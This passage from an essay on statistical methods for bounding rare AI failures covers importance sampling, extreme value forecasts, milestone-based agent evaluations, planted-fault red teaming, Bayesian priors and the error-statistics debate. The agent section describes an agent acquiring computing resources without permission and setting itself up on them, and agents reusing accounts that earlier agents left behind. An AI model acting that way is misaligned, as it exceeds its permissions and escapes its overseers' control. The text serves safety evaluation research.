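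Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the extreme region that matters, and some of the activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any possible input. Evaluators can test the method on events common enough to count directly, but this check becomes less certain as events get rarer. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the counted probability used as the reference has a standard error of almost 50%. Good agreement at 1 in 10,000 is also weak evidence of good agreement at 1 in a billion.

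### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Parulekar and Liu also summarise an approach that Erik Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. For each query in a modest test set, evaluators measure the *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. They then use extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast the risk when the model gets many more queries.

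In an invented example of this reasoning, 100 of 10,000 test queries have an elicitation probability above 1 in 100,000, ten are above 1 in 10,000, and one is above 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the threshold leaves a tenth as many queries. If the pattern continues, about one query in a million will produce the behaviour at least 1 time in 10, although the worst query in the test set produces it only about 1 time in 1,000.

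This forecast uses much more information than a count of failures, since a query that has never produced the behaviour can still contribute a small probability to the pattern. Its weak point is the assumption that the pattern continues. The forecast would be far too high if the model had a safeguard that kept every elicitation probability below 1 in 100, and too low if future users asked about something absent from the test set, where the model behaves much worse.

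The evaluator can test the extrapolation by making a forecast from 1,000 queries and comparing it with what happens on the other 9,000. A successful forecast is a reason to trust the pattern over a tenfold range if the forecast would probably have missed had the pattern been wrong. A forecast for a billion queries goes five orders of magnitude beyond the test set, where the evaluator has no such check.

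### Bounds computed from a model's own probabilities

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that estimates like those of Wu and Hilton and of Jones and colleagues come without guarantees. Nazeri and colleagues' method gives a guaranteed bound, but only for one fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can therefore calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

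The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers the program missed would only add to it. The bound is still correct if the program searches in the wrong places, but it will be low.

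In experiments with three fairly small models, each search had a budget of about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced no harmful answers, but the search usually found some. The search's highest lower bound on the probability of harm for a single prompt was about 1.3 in a million. This bound has no sampling error, so it refutes the claim that the model's probability of harm on that prompt is below 1 in a million. It can't support the claim that the probability is low. The upper bound for the same prompt still came from ordinary sampling and was 10%.

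These bounds depend on how well the scorer identifies failures. In three of the four experiments, the scorer flagged any answer that contained a word from a short list, so the bound applies to the probability that such a word appears, even in a harmless answer. The bounds also hold only if the deployed system picks its tokens with the probabilities that the evaluator used. The evaluator can check this by comparing the calculated probabilities of common answers with how often those answers occur.

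In principle, the same tree also gives an upper bound. If the harmless answers found so far have a total probability of 0.99, the probability of harm is at most 0.01. This is impractical for long answers, because there are so many possible answers that the ones found account for almost none of the total probability. But it works well if the assistant only has to choose one of five delivery statuses. The evaluator can then calculate the assistant's exact probability of failure on each request, and the only remaining uncertainty about $p$ comes from the sample of requests.

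### Agents that need several steps

Some failures happen only after a long series of actions. For example, an AI agent might acquire computing resources without permission and set itself up on them. An agent may never complete the whole series in an evaluation, so evaluators sometimes divide the task into milestones and run the agent from a prepared starting point for each. A clean result means that the agent passed none of the milestones.

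Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyzed a published evaluation in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would have had a 2.5% chance of failing all forty runs. If the milestones are independent, such an agent has about a 1 in 16,600 chance ($0.088^4$) of passing all four in a row. Forty failed runs of the complete task would have given an upper bound of 8.8% on the chance of completing it.

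This is multilevel splitting again, with milestones as levels, and it greatly reduces the number of trials. But an agent in use may try many times, and the limit that the same 40 runs place on its chance of eventually succeeding depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that this chance is at most 1%, and counts each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the clean result supports that claim for up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps all its progress, the result supports it for only ten.

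The difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time has less than a 0.6% chance of finishing if it starts again after every failure. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, and its chance is about 98%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that bounding the risk at 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 clean runs if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if no failure erases any.

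Ending a run doesn't necessarily erase the agent's progress. In AISI's test on simulated networks, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. Evaluators therefore need to find out what persists after a failed attempt, such as files, passwords or notes.

The calculation also assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the 40 runs don't test this. Suppose that in 8.8% of cases the agent finds a strategy that gets it past every milestone, and otherwise it passes none. Separate runs from fresh starting points would look the same, but the agent's chance of completing the whole task would be 8.8% instead of 1 in 16,600.

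One way to check the calculation is to let agents continue from whatever point they reach on their own. If agents that pass the first milestone then pass the second more often than agents started from the prepared point, the calculation underestimates the risk. When no agent passes the first milestone, the evaluator has to run this check on an easier version of the task or with a more capable agent, and assume that the result also holds for the original task and agent.

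### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Many evaluators look for failures deliberately instead of drawing tasks at random. A team might start from a suspicious answer by an assistant and try variations until it fails. A claim that the assistant never reveals another customer's address is refuted by one confirmed case, however the team found it.

But the team's success rate isn't the assistant's failure rate. If 12 of its 5,000 attempts succeed, the 0.24% reflects how the team chose its attempts. Real customers might send such requests every day or once in a century. Parulekar and Liu distinguish finding a failure from estimating its probability. Estimating the probability requires $P$ and $Q$ from the importance sampling formula, and a team that follows its hunches can't say how probable each of its attempts was.

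The team can use the failures it found to estimate or bound a failure rate. If one of the failing requests makes up 1 in 20,000 of the requests in the company's log, and the assistant always fails on it, the failure rate over that period was at least 1 in 20,000. The failures can also suggest which tasks to draw more often in a new evaluation with known probabilities. Kim and colleagues' method first searches for failure-prone values, then samples them with recorded probabilities.

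People can cause some failures deliberately, and for these the rate among ordinary requests isn't what matters. Someone who finds a request that makes the assistant reveal addresses can send it as often as they like, even if no honest customer would ever write it. The claim to test is that a person with a given amount of skill and time wouldn't find such a request, so each trial should be a search by a person with that skill and time.

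An unsuccessful search is a severe test if it would probably have found the fault had there been one. The evaluator can measure that probability by planting faults, instead of inferring it from the team's effort. Suppose the developer makes 60 copies of the assistant and plants a different fault in each, any of which would reveal an address. The evaluator mixes these with unaltered copies and gives the team the same time and tools for each copy as it had for the real assistant. If the team finds all 60 faults, then by the rule of three its chance of finding such a fault is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Its failure to find one in the real assistant is then strong evidence that the assistant has no fault of that kind. If the team finds only 30 of the 60, that failure is weak evidence.

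Having a team search for faults can be a far more severe test than random sampling. If a fault affects 1 request in a million, 5,000 random requests have a 0.5% chance of revealing it, while a good team may have a 95% chance with the same number of attempts. The team's chance is estimated by planting faults, so the estimate depends on how closely those faults resemble real ones, and the developer can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. The estimate also applies to one fault at a time. Even if the team reliably finds faults that affect at least 1 request in a million, the assistant could still have hundreds of rarer ones that together cause a much higher failure rate.

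## Bayesian estimates of a failure rate

An evaluator usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how often the previous version failed. A Bayesian calculation uses this knowledge, which the severity formula leaves out. The evaluator first expresses it as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the *prior*, and then updates the prior with the test results to get the *posterior*.

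The posterior gives a probability that the claim is true, which is how many people misread a confidence level. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a tool that relies on confidence intervals to analyse evaluations, but says that posterior probabilities are closer to how practitioners read those intervals.

### Updating a prior

By Bayes's theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For counts of failures, the usual prior is a *beta distribution*, written Beta($a$, $b$), because it has the same mathematical form as the binomial likelihood:

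$$\underbrace{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}_{\text{prior}} \times \underbrace{p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}}_{\text{likelihood}} = \underbrace{p^{a+x-1}(1-p)^{b+n-x-1}}_{\text{posterior}}.$$

The posterior is therefore Beta($a+x$, $b+n-x$). The evaluator adds the $x$ failures to $a$ and the $n-x$ successes to $b$, so the prior works as if the evaluator had already seen $a$ failures and $b$ successes.

The *uniform* prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally probable. If the assistant that answers questions about orders completes 300 tasks without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 301), and the probability that $p$ is below 1% is

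$$1 - 0.99^{301} \approx 0.951.$$

The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and gives 0.986.

Evaluators can also use the posterior to predict the assistant's future performance. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should report the probability of no failures over a stated number of future tasks, which is how software engineers define reliability. With the uniform prior, this probability is $301/(301+m)$ for the next $m$ tasks, or 50% for the next 300 tasks and 9% for the next 3,000. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 71% and 30%, respectively.

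### Why the uniform prior nearly reproduces severity

The severity of the claim that $p$ is below 1% is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, also about 0.951. The exponent in the posterior is one higher because the calculation integrates $(1-p)^{300}$ over the possible rates. In general, the posterior probability from a uniform prior equals the severity the claim would have after one more success. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the same relationship for driverless cars, where the two methods differ by exactly one mile in the fatality-free driving they require.

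The numbers still mean different things. Severity supposes that $p$ is 1% and gives the probability of a worse result than the actual one. The posterior takes the actual result as given and says how probable it is that $p$ is below 1%. They almost coincide only for this prior. (For an exact match, the prior would have to be proportional to $1/(1-p)$, which puts infinite weight on failure rates just short of 100%.)

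For the claim that $p$ is below 0.1%, the severity and the posterior probability from a uniform prior are both 0.26. An evaluator who really held that prior could assign a probability of 0.74 to $p$ being at least 0.1%, but only because they assigned it 0.999 before the test.

### Choosing a prior

The uniform prior gives a probability of one half to the assistant failing on more than half of its tasks, so it is less neutral than it looks. It treats every number of failures from 0 to 300 in 300 tasks as equally likely, which makes the average 150. A developer about to release an assistant would hardly expect that many. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends simulating results from a prior to see whether they are plausible, and points out that a uniform prior is often unreasonable.

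Having no information doesn't single out one prior, because a prior that is flat on one scale isn't flat on another. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) gives three examples. The uniform prior is flat in the rate itself, the Jeffreys prior is flat in the arcsine of the rate's square root, and the Haldane prior is flat in the logarithm of the odds. The Haldane prior is the limit of Beta($a$, $a$) as $a$ goes to zero. In that limit, a single success makes the evaluator practically certain that the assistant never fails.

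The next table shows the probability that $p$ is below 1% under several priors. The two pessimistic priors both have an average failure rate of 10%, but one carries as much weight as 20 earlier tasks and the other as much as 50.

| Prior | Before testing | 0 failures in 300 | 1 failure in 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.010 | 0.951 | 0.804 |
| Jeffreys | 0.064 | 0.986 | 0.890 |
| Pessimistic, Beta(2, 18) | 0.015 | 0.829 | 0.619 |
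| More pessimistic, Beta(5, 45) | 0.0001 | 0.272 | 0.140 |
| Half on $p = 0$, half uniform | 0.505 | 0.9998 | 0.804 |

Depending on the prior, 300 trials with no failures can leave an evaluator almost certain of the claim or fairly sure that it is false. With tens of thousands of trials, these priors would give similar answers unless the true rate was very close to 1%.

The claim in the last row, "the assistant never fails", has a posterior probability of zero after any number of successes, just as its severity is zero. This is because a beta prior gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, and *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) notes that a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero keeps it whatever the data. An evaluator who thinks the claim might be true has to give it some prior probability.

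Harold Jeffreys, the statistician after whom the Jeffreys prior is named, proposed setting aside an equal share of the prior for each extreme, never failing and always failing, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008). If each share is a quarter, the probability of "never fails" after $n$ successes is $(n+1)/(n+3)$, according to *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020). After 300 tasks without a failure, that probability is 0.993.

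This is a surprisingly strong conclusion from 300 tasks, and it depends on how the rest of the prior is distributed. If the rest is uniform, the probability of a clean result from an imperfect assistant is only 1 in 301, while a perfect assistant is certain to produce one. Even an evaluator who starts with a 1% probability that the assistant never fails will then end up at 75%. But if the other 99% is on a failure rate of 0.1%, a clean result was likely anyway, and the 1% rises only to about 1.3%.

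Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, suggest judging a prior partly by whether the analyst has stated it openly and justified it with evidence that others can check. An evaluator could base a prior on the failure rates of earlier versions of the system and show how the estimated failure rate changes under other reasonable priors. A reader who distrusts the prior can then redo the calculation with a different one.

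### Sharing information between groups of tasks

The earlier results behind a prior can also come from other kinds of task. Suppose an assistant's failure rates across many categories of request vary like a Beta(2, 98) distribution, which has a mean of 2%. The evaluator can use this distribution as the prior for each category:

| Result in the category | Observed rate | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
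| 0 failures in 20 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 2 failures in 20 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 20 failures in 200 | 10% | 7.3% |

The posterior means lie between the observed rates and the overall 2%. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, and it is stronger for categories with fewer trials. A *hierarchical model* estimates the shared distribution and the individual rates together, so the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how much the categories differ. The model pools the categories' results almost completely if they turn out to be alike and keeps them nearly separate if they differ a lot.

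HiBayES, developed at AISI, is a framework and software package for such models. In a simplified version, the success rate $q_j$ in group $j$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j} = \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma).$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, $\mu$ is the typical value across groups, and $\sigma$ measures how much the groups differ. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have their own priors. Groups can also contain smaller groups, such as two coding benchmarks within a coding domain.

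Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. The average over all the tasks is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning tasks. They say this simple average overestimates overall performance, which HiBayES puts midway between the success rates for the two domains. But the right weights depend on what the claim is about. If 85% of users' requests were reasoning tasks, 78% would be about right. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make a similar objection, and their hierarchical model weights each domain by how often it occurs in use.

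Results on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, provide a better argument for HiBayES. The agents ran 165 tasks about ten times each, and usually either passed a given task every time or failed it every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model, which treats the repeated runs as independent.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports another advantage of hierarchical models. On an agent benchmark, their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. Stability is useful when each run is expensive, but a prior that dominates the data also produces stable estimates, even if they are wrong. NIST likewise found that such models estimate uncertainty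 more efficiently than simpler methods when well specified, but depend on more assumptions.

These assumptions can distort the estimate when failures are rare. One example in the HiBayES paper uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall log-odds. That prior is reasonable for a benchmark where a model might get anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths of the questions right. For the assistant, it would give a failure rate below 1% a prior probability of about 2 in a million, and 300 trials without a failure would raise that probability only to about 0.26. The simulation that Luettgau and colleagues recommend would reveal the problem before the evaluation.

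The prior for $\sigma$ matters too. If no group has a failure, the data provide very little evidence about how much failure rates differ between groups. An evaluator who assumes that they differ little will estimate almost the same low failure rate for Spanish requests as for all the others, even if only 15 of the 300 tasks were in Spanish. That estimate comes mostly from the assumption rather than from the 15 tasks.

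### Conservative Bayesian inference

An evaluator who can't justify any single prior can do the calculation for a set of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this for language models and report the resulting range of posteriors. Suppose an evaluator gives the prior the weight of 100 tasks but can only say its mean lies between 0.5% and 3%. After 300 tasks without a failure, the probability that $p$ is below 1% is between 0.76 and 0.995.

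*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires even fewer assumptions. The evaluator states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the claim. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues developed the method for safety-critical systems, where an unjustified assumption in the prior could make a dangerous system look safe.

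Suppose the evaluator is 80% confident, from experience with similar assistants, that $p$ is at most 0.1%, and has no opinion about how the probability is spread within or above that range. The claim is that $p$ is below 1%, and there are no failures in 300 tasks. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.1%, because that is the rate in the range at which a clean result is least probable. It puts the other 20% at exactly 1%, which makes the claim false but explains the clean result better than any higher rate would. The posterior probability of the claim is then at least

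$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.999^{300}}{0.8 \times 0.999^{300} + 0.2 \times 0.99^{300}} \approx \frac{0.593}{0.593 + 0.010} \approx 0.984.$$

This evaluator needs 173 clean trials to reach a probability of 0.95, compared with 299 for a severity of 0.95. An evaluator who starts out only 10% confident needs 569. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for the claim that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. An evaluator who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

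The method can give extremely pessimistic results after a failure. Suppose the evaluator also believes that no assistant fails less than 1 time in a million. If there is one failure in 300 tasks, the least favourable prior moves the 80% prior probability from a failure rate of 0.1% to a rate of 1 in a million, because an assistant that good would almost never fail in 300 tasks. The posterior probability of the claim falls to 0.8%, and the evaluator needs a total of 1,073 tasks with no other failure to reach 95%.

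This result is hard to take at face value because nobody believes that every good assistant fails exactly 1 time in a million, but the evaluator's stated beliefs don't rule that out. Zhao and colleagues note that the method becomes less pessimistic when the evaluator states additional justified beliefs. Here, it would help to state how likely it is that $p$ lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, for example.

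A prior also has to be least favourable for the specific quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. In the clean case above, putting the 20% probability at a failure rate of 1% gives an expected failure rate of 0.115% after the test, while putting it at about 0.46% gives 0.128%. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another can make a system look better than the evaluator's beliefs justify.

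The method also applies to new versions of a system. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the evaluator is certain that the new one is no worse, those miles count in full and the new version needs no further testing. If the evaluator is only 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and if the evaluator is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more.

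A long clean record for the old version can count against the new one. In the least favourable prior, the cases where the new version is worse are those where the old version was almost perfect. Each additional clean mile by the old version makes it more probable that the old version was almost perfect, and so that the new version is worse.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lets evaluators state how confident they are that one run's outcome affects the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for driverless cars in which a small early deployment provides evidence for a larger one.

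### The evidential ceiling

An evaluator can also keep the prior and the evidence separate. If the evaluator compares just two failure rates, the odds between them after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so evaluators who disagree about the prior odds can still agree on the factor by which the result should change them.

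Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the most that one result can shift these odds the *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. For evidence that a system is acceptable, the ceiling is the likelihood ratio of a clean result. If $p_u$ is an unacceptable rate and $p_s$ an acceptable one, this is

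$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

Values near 1 mean that the result hardly distinguishes the rates, and values near 0 mean that it strongly favours the acceptable one. Kaur usually sets $p_s$ to half of $p_u$ and takes 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests:

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Severity of "$p$ is below the higher rate" |
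| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.995 |

If the two rates start out equally probable, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to 44% in the first row and to 7% in the second. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size can support claims about common failures but not about rare ones. Even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 70,000. An evaluator who requires the odds to fall below some limit before release can therefore calculate in advance whether a clean result could be enough.

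If the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result in 520 trials and a single failure both favour the lower rate. The single failure favours it by a factor of about seven, because even a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6 failures on average. Kaur's paper presents it as a surprise that, at a rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure, but the clean result isn't outweighing evidence of danger here.

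In the table, the likelihood ratio and severity agree about which evaluation is more informative. In fact, when one rate is half the other and both are small, the likelihood ratio is roughly the square root of one minus the severity. The two measures separate when the acceptable rate changes. After 520 clean trials, the claim that $p$ is below 1% has a severity of 0.995 whatever the alternative, but the likelihood ratio varies:

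| Acceptable rate compared with 1% | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9% | 0.59 |
| 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.005 |

Severity depends only on how probable a clean result is at 1%, while the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable it is at the rate being compared with 1%. If that rate is 0.9%, a clean result would be surprising there too, so it is only weak evidence for 0.9% over 1%, even though it is strong evidence that $p$ is below 1%.

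The reverse can also happen. The same 520 clean trials are about 110 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 1%, but the claim that $p$ is below 0.1% has a severity of only 0.41. The ratio leaves out the rates in between. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has a 21% chance of a clean result, so the evaluation is far from ruling that rate out. An evaluator who reports only the ratio could give the impression that the failure rate is probably about 0.1%, when the result shows only that 0.1% explains the data much better than 1% does.

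Kaur extends the calculation to *red teaming*, in which people try to provoke a failure. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of provoking harm from an unacceptable model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. One unsuccessful search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If the chance with an acceptable model is 85% instead, the ratio is 0.67, which is weak evidence. A severity calculation based only on the chance of success against an unacceptable model doesn't distinguish the two cases, because that chance is 90% in both.

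Estimating these probabilities takes extra tests. To estimate the 90%, Kaur recommends running the same search on a reference model known to produce the harm, much as an evaluator can plant faults in copies of an assistant. The probability for acceptable models is harder to estimate because it requires models already known to be acceptable. Each trial is a whole search, so repeating one means starting again with a different person, or at least with no memory of the first attempt.

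## The dispute between error statisticians and Bayesians

When 300 planned trials produce no failures, a Bayesian with a uniform prior and an error statistician both assign 0.951 to the claim that $p$ is below 1%. The error statistician changes that number if the evaluator would have stopped at a different point or had ten systems to choose from, but many Bayesians think a stopping rule is irrelevant once the data are in. They also object that severity leaves out how common good systems are.

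### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, two results are the same evidence about $p$ if their likelihoods are proportional for every value of $p$. In the earlier example of three failures in 300 trials, the likelihood is $4{,}455{,}100\,p^3(1-p)^{297}$ if the evaluator fixed 300 trials in advance, and $44{,}551\,p^3(1-p)^{297}$ if the plan was to stop at the third failure. The first is 100 times the second for every $p$, so under the principle the two results are the same evidence. Severity violates the principle, since the claim that $p$ is below 2% passed with severity 0.851 under the first plan and 0.939 under the second.

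For a Bayesian whose prior doesn't depend on the plan, the principle follows from Bayes's theorem, since the factor of 100 cancels. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that many frequentists are committed to it too, because it follows from two principles they accept:

1. *Sufficiency*. If a summary of the data omits only details whose probabilities, given the summary, don't depend on $p$, then results with the same summary are the same evidence about $p$.
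2. *Conditionality*. If a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been the only one planned.

Suppose the evaluator tosses a fair coin, fixes 300 trials if it lands heads, and stops at the third failure if it lands tails. The evaluation ends with three failures in 300 trials. Given that result, the probability of heads is 100/101 whatever $p$ is, so knowing how the coin landed adds no information about $p$. By sufficiency, the result is the same evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails. By conditionality, the result in each case is the same evidence as it would be if the evaluator had used that stopping rule without tossing a coin. So the two original evaluations, which involved no coin, are the same evidence. The same argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

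Mayo objected in 2014 that this argument is unsound. For a frequentist, the evidence in a result depends on its sampling distribution (the probabilities of all the results the experiment could have had). Leaving out the coin means averaging over both plans, which gives a severity of 0.895 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Conditionality requires using only the plan the evaluator followed, which gives 0.851 or 0.939, depending on the plan. No single analysis can do both, so Mayo thinks a frequentist can hold both principles without accepting Birnbaum's conclusion.

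In 2015, the philosopher Greg Gandenberger defended Birnbaum against the charge of fallacy. He also published a new proof that avoids two other replies to the original. Birnbaum's argument looks valid if his principles are only claims about which results are equal evidence, because equality carries over from one step to the next and no step requires calculating a severity.

On that reading, though, an error statistician has a reason to reject sufficiency in its general form. The coin determined the stopping rule, and she thinks the stopping rule matters. She can apply conditionality first and then use sufficiency only within the plan the evaluator followed. Gandenberger himself urges caution about using such proofs against frequentist methods.

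### Stopping and selection for a Bayesian

Not all Bayesian methods obey the likelihood principle. The Jeffreys prior, for example, depends on the sampling plan. It is Beta(½, ½) if the evaluator fixes the number of trials, but proportional to $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$ if the evaluator stops at a set number of failures. After three failures in 300 trials, the posterior probability that $p$ is below 2% is about 0.90 under the first plan and 0.94 under the second. With a uniform prior, it is 0.85 under both. In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo cites a textbook's concession that objective Bayesians, who choose priors by formal rules like this one, have to live with some violations of the principle.

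Mayo's main complaint is about Bayesians who do obey it. A researcher who keeps sampling until a result looks significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. She argues that ignoring the sampling plan also lets the researcher always find a strong *Bayes factor* against it. (A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which a hypothesis that covers many values gets the average of their likelihoods, weighted by a prior.)

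This is true if the researcher compares the null hypothesis with whatever value fits the data best, but not if the null hypothesis is a single value and the researcher fixes the alternative, or a proper prior over the alternatives, in advance. In that case, the chance that the Bayes factor against a true null hypothesis ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by the same inequality that limits e-values.

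A Bayesian can also defend stopping at any time by arguing that posteriors stay accurate on average. Suppose an evaluator stops as soon as the posterior probability that the failure rate $p$ is below 1% reaches 0.95. If the failure rates of the tested systems are distributed like the prior, at least 95% of the accepted claims will be true. But a system that fails exactly 1% of the time will pass if testing continues long enough. The error statistician wants a guarantee that holds for each system, not just the Bayesian's average over systems.

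Selection is different from stopping, because it can change the likelihood. Recall the developer who tests ten variants on 300 tasks each and announces one with no failures, which lowers the severity of "$p$ is below 1%" from 0.95 to 0.60. Suppose the ten variants are trivial rewordings of one another with the same failure rate, and the developer reveals only that at least one was clean. The likelihood is then

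$$1 - \left(1 - (1-p)^{300}\right)^{10}.$$

With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that $p$ is below 1% falls from 0.95 to about 0.85. The likelihood ratio between failure rates of 0.1% and 1% falls from 15 to 2.5. A Bayesian who knows about the other nine variants therefore has to account for them, and one who doesn't will be misled.

If the variants' failure rates are unrelated, the search doesn't change the Bayesian's posterior of 0.951, because the other variants' results carry no information about the chosen one. The error statistician still reports 0.60, so the two sides disagree even though they have the same facts.

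Some Bayesians would account for a search by giving a low prior to any hypothesis it produced. Mayo replies that a search makes the test less able to reveal an error, without making the hypothesis less believable. She also quotes the Bayesian Dennis Lindley, who asked why knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it.

### The base-rate argument

Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, of which 50 fail on 0.1% of tasks and 950 fail on 1%. It runs each system on 300 random tasks. About 37 of the first group and 47 of the second will have no failures, so the claim that the failure rate $p$ is below 1% is true for only 44% of the systems with no failures. Yet the claim passes with a severity of 0.95 for every one of them.

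The philosopher Colin Howson used a case like this to argue that error statistics is unsound. Dethier (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reconstructs the argument with a medical test that is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a person drawn at random tests positive. The argument has four premises:

1. Error statistics recommends a hypothesis test for deciding whether this person has the disease.
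2. If so, it recommends believing that they have it, because a positive result is improbable for a healthy person.
3. The probability that they have it is only about 2%.
4. A theory that recommends believing something so improbable is unsound.

Mayo rejects the first premise. The person is a random draw from a population with a known rate of disease, so the error statistician can use that rate as a prior and calculate the 2%. Hypothesis tests are for cases where no such rate is available. Dethier finds the same position in the work of Ronald Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, and concludes that Mayo is clearly right.

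Howson had anticipated this reply and called it irrelevant, because the test meets the conditions for severity whether or not anyone recommends using it. Dethier answers that what a rule would imply outside its stated domain doesn't make it unsound. Nobody faults formal logic for giving strange results when applied to strings of symbols that aren't sentences.

This clears error statistics of the fallacy, but it also limits the use of severity. If the company draws one of its 84 passing systems at random, an error statistician should say that the system has a 0.44 probability of being good. The 0.95 still correctly describes the test, since only about 5% of the bad systems pass it.

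The philosopher Peter Achinstein argues that even if error statisticians don't commit the fallacy, the example shows that error probabilities and posterior probabilities can differ. He thinks posterior probabilities are what we care about, so in his view passing a severe test isn't a good enough reason to believe a claim. Mayo replies that scientists want to know how well a test has probed a claim.

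Dethier supports her with an argument from epistemology. A ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 is almost certain to lose, but many philosophers deny that its owner *knows* it will lose, because the owner would believe the same of the winning ticket. Similarly, if 9,999 in 10,000 systems are good, an evaluator who approves every system untested will rarely be wrong, but would approve a bad system just as readily. Error probabilities measure whether a method would respond to the difference between a good system and a bad one. Dethier concludes that Achinstein has not justified his assumption that only posterior probabilities matter. Because the argument makes both kinds of probability relevant, it gives an evaluator no reason to ignore a good base rate.

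Mayo also objects to how Bayesians use base rates. In Dethier's version of her example, Isaac lives in a poor town where only 1 in 1,000 residents is ready for college. He passes a readiness test that is wrong 5% of the time. If the town's rate is the prior, his probability of being ready is only about 2%, so there was little point in taking the test. Mayo thinks it is wrong to let a statistic about his neighbours outweigh good evidence about him.

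Dethier finds this argument no more decisive than Howson's. A subjective Bayesian doesn't have to adopt the town's rate as the prior for Isaac, and committed Bayesians can say that a bad prior is a bad input and doesn't show a flaw in the theory.

### When AI systems have a base rate

An evaluator can use a base rate like the company's 5% if three things are true. Somebody must have measured the failure rates of many comparable systems much more precisely than a 300-task evaluation can. Those measurements must use the same kind of task and the same definition of failure. And the system under test must be like a random draw from those systems.

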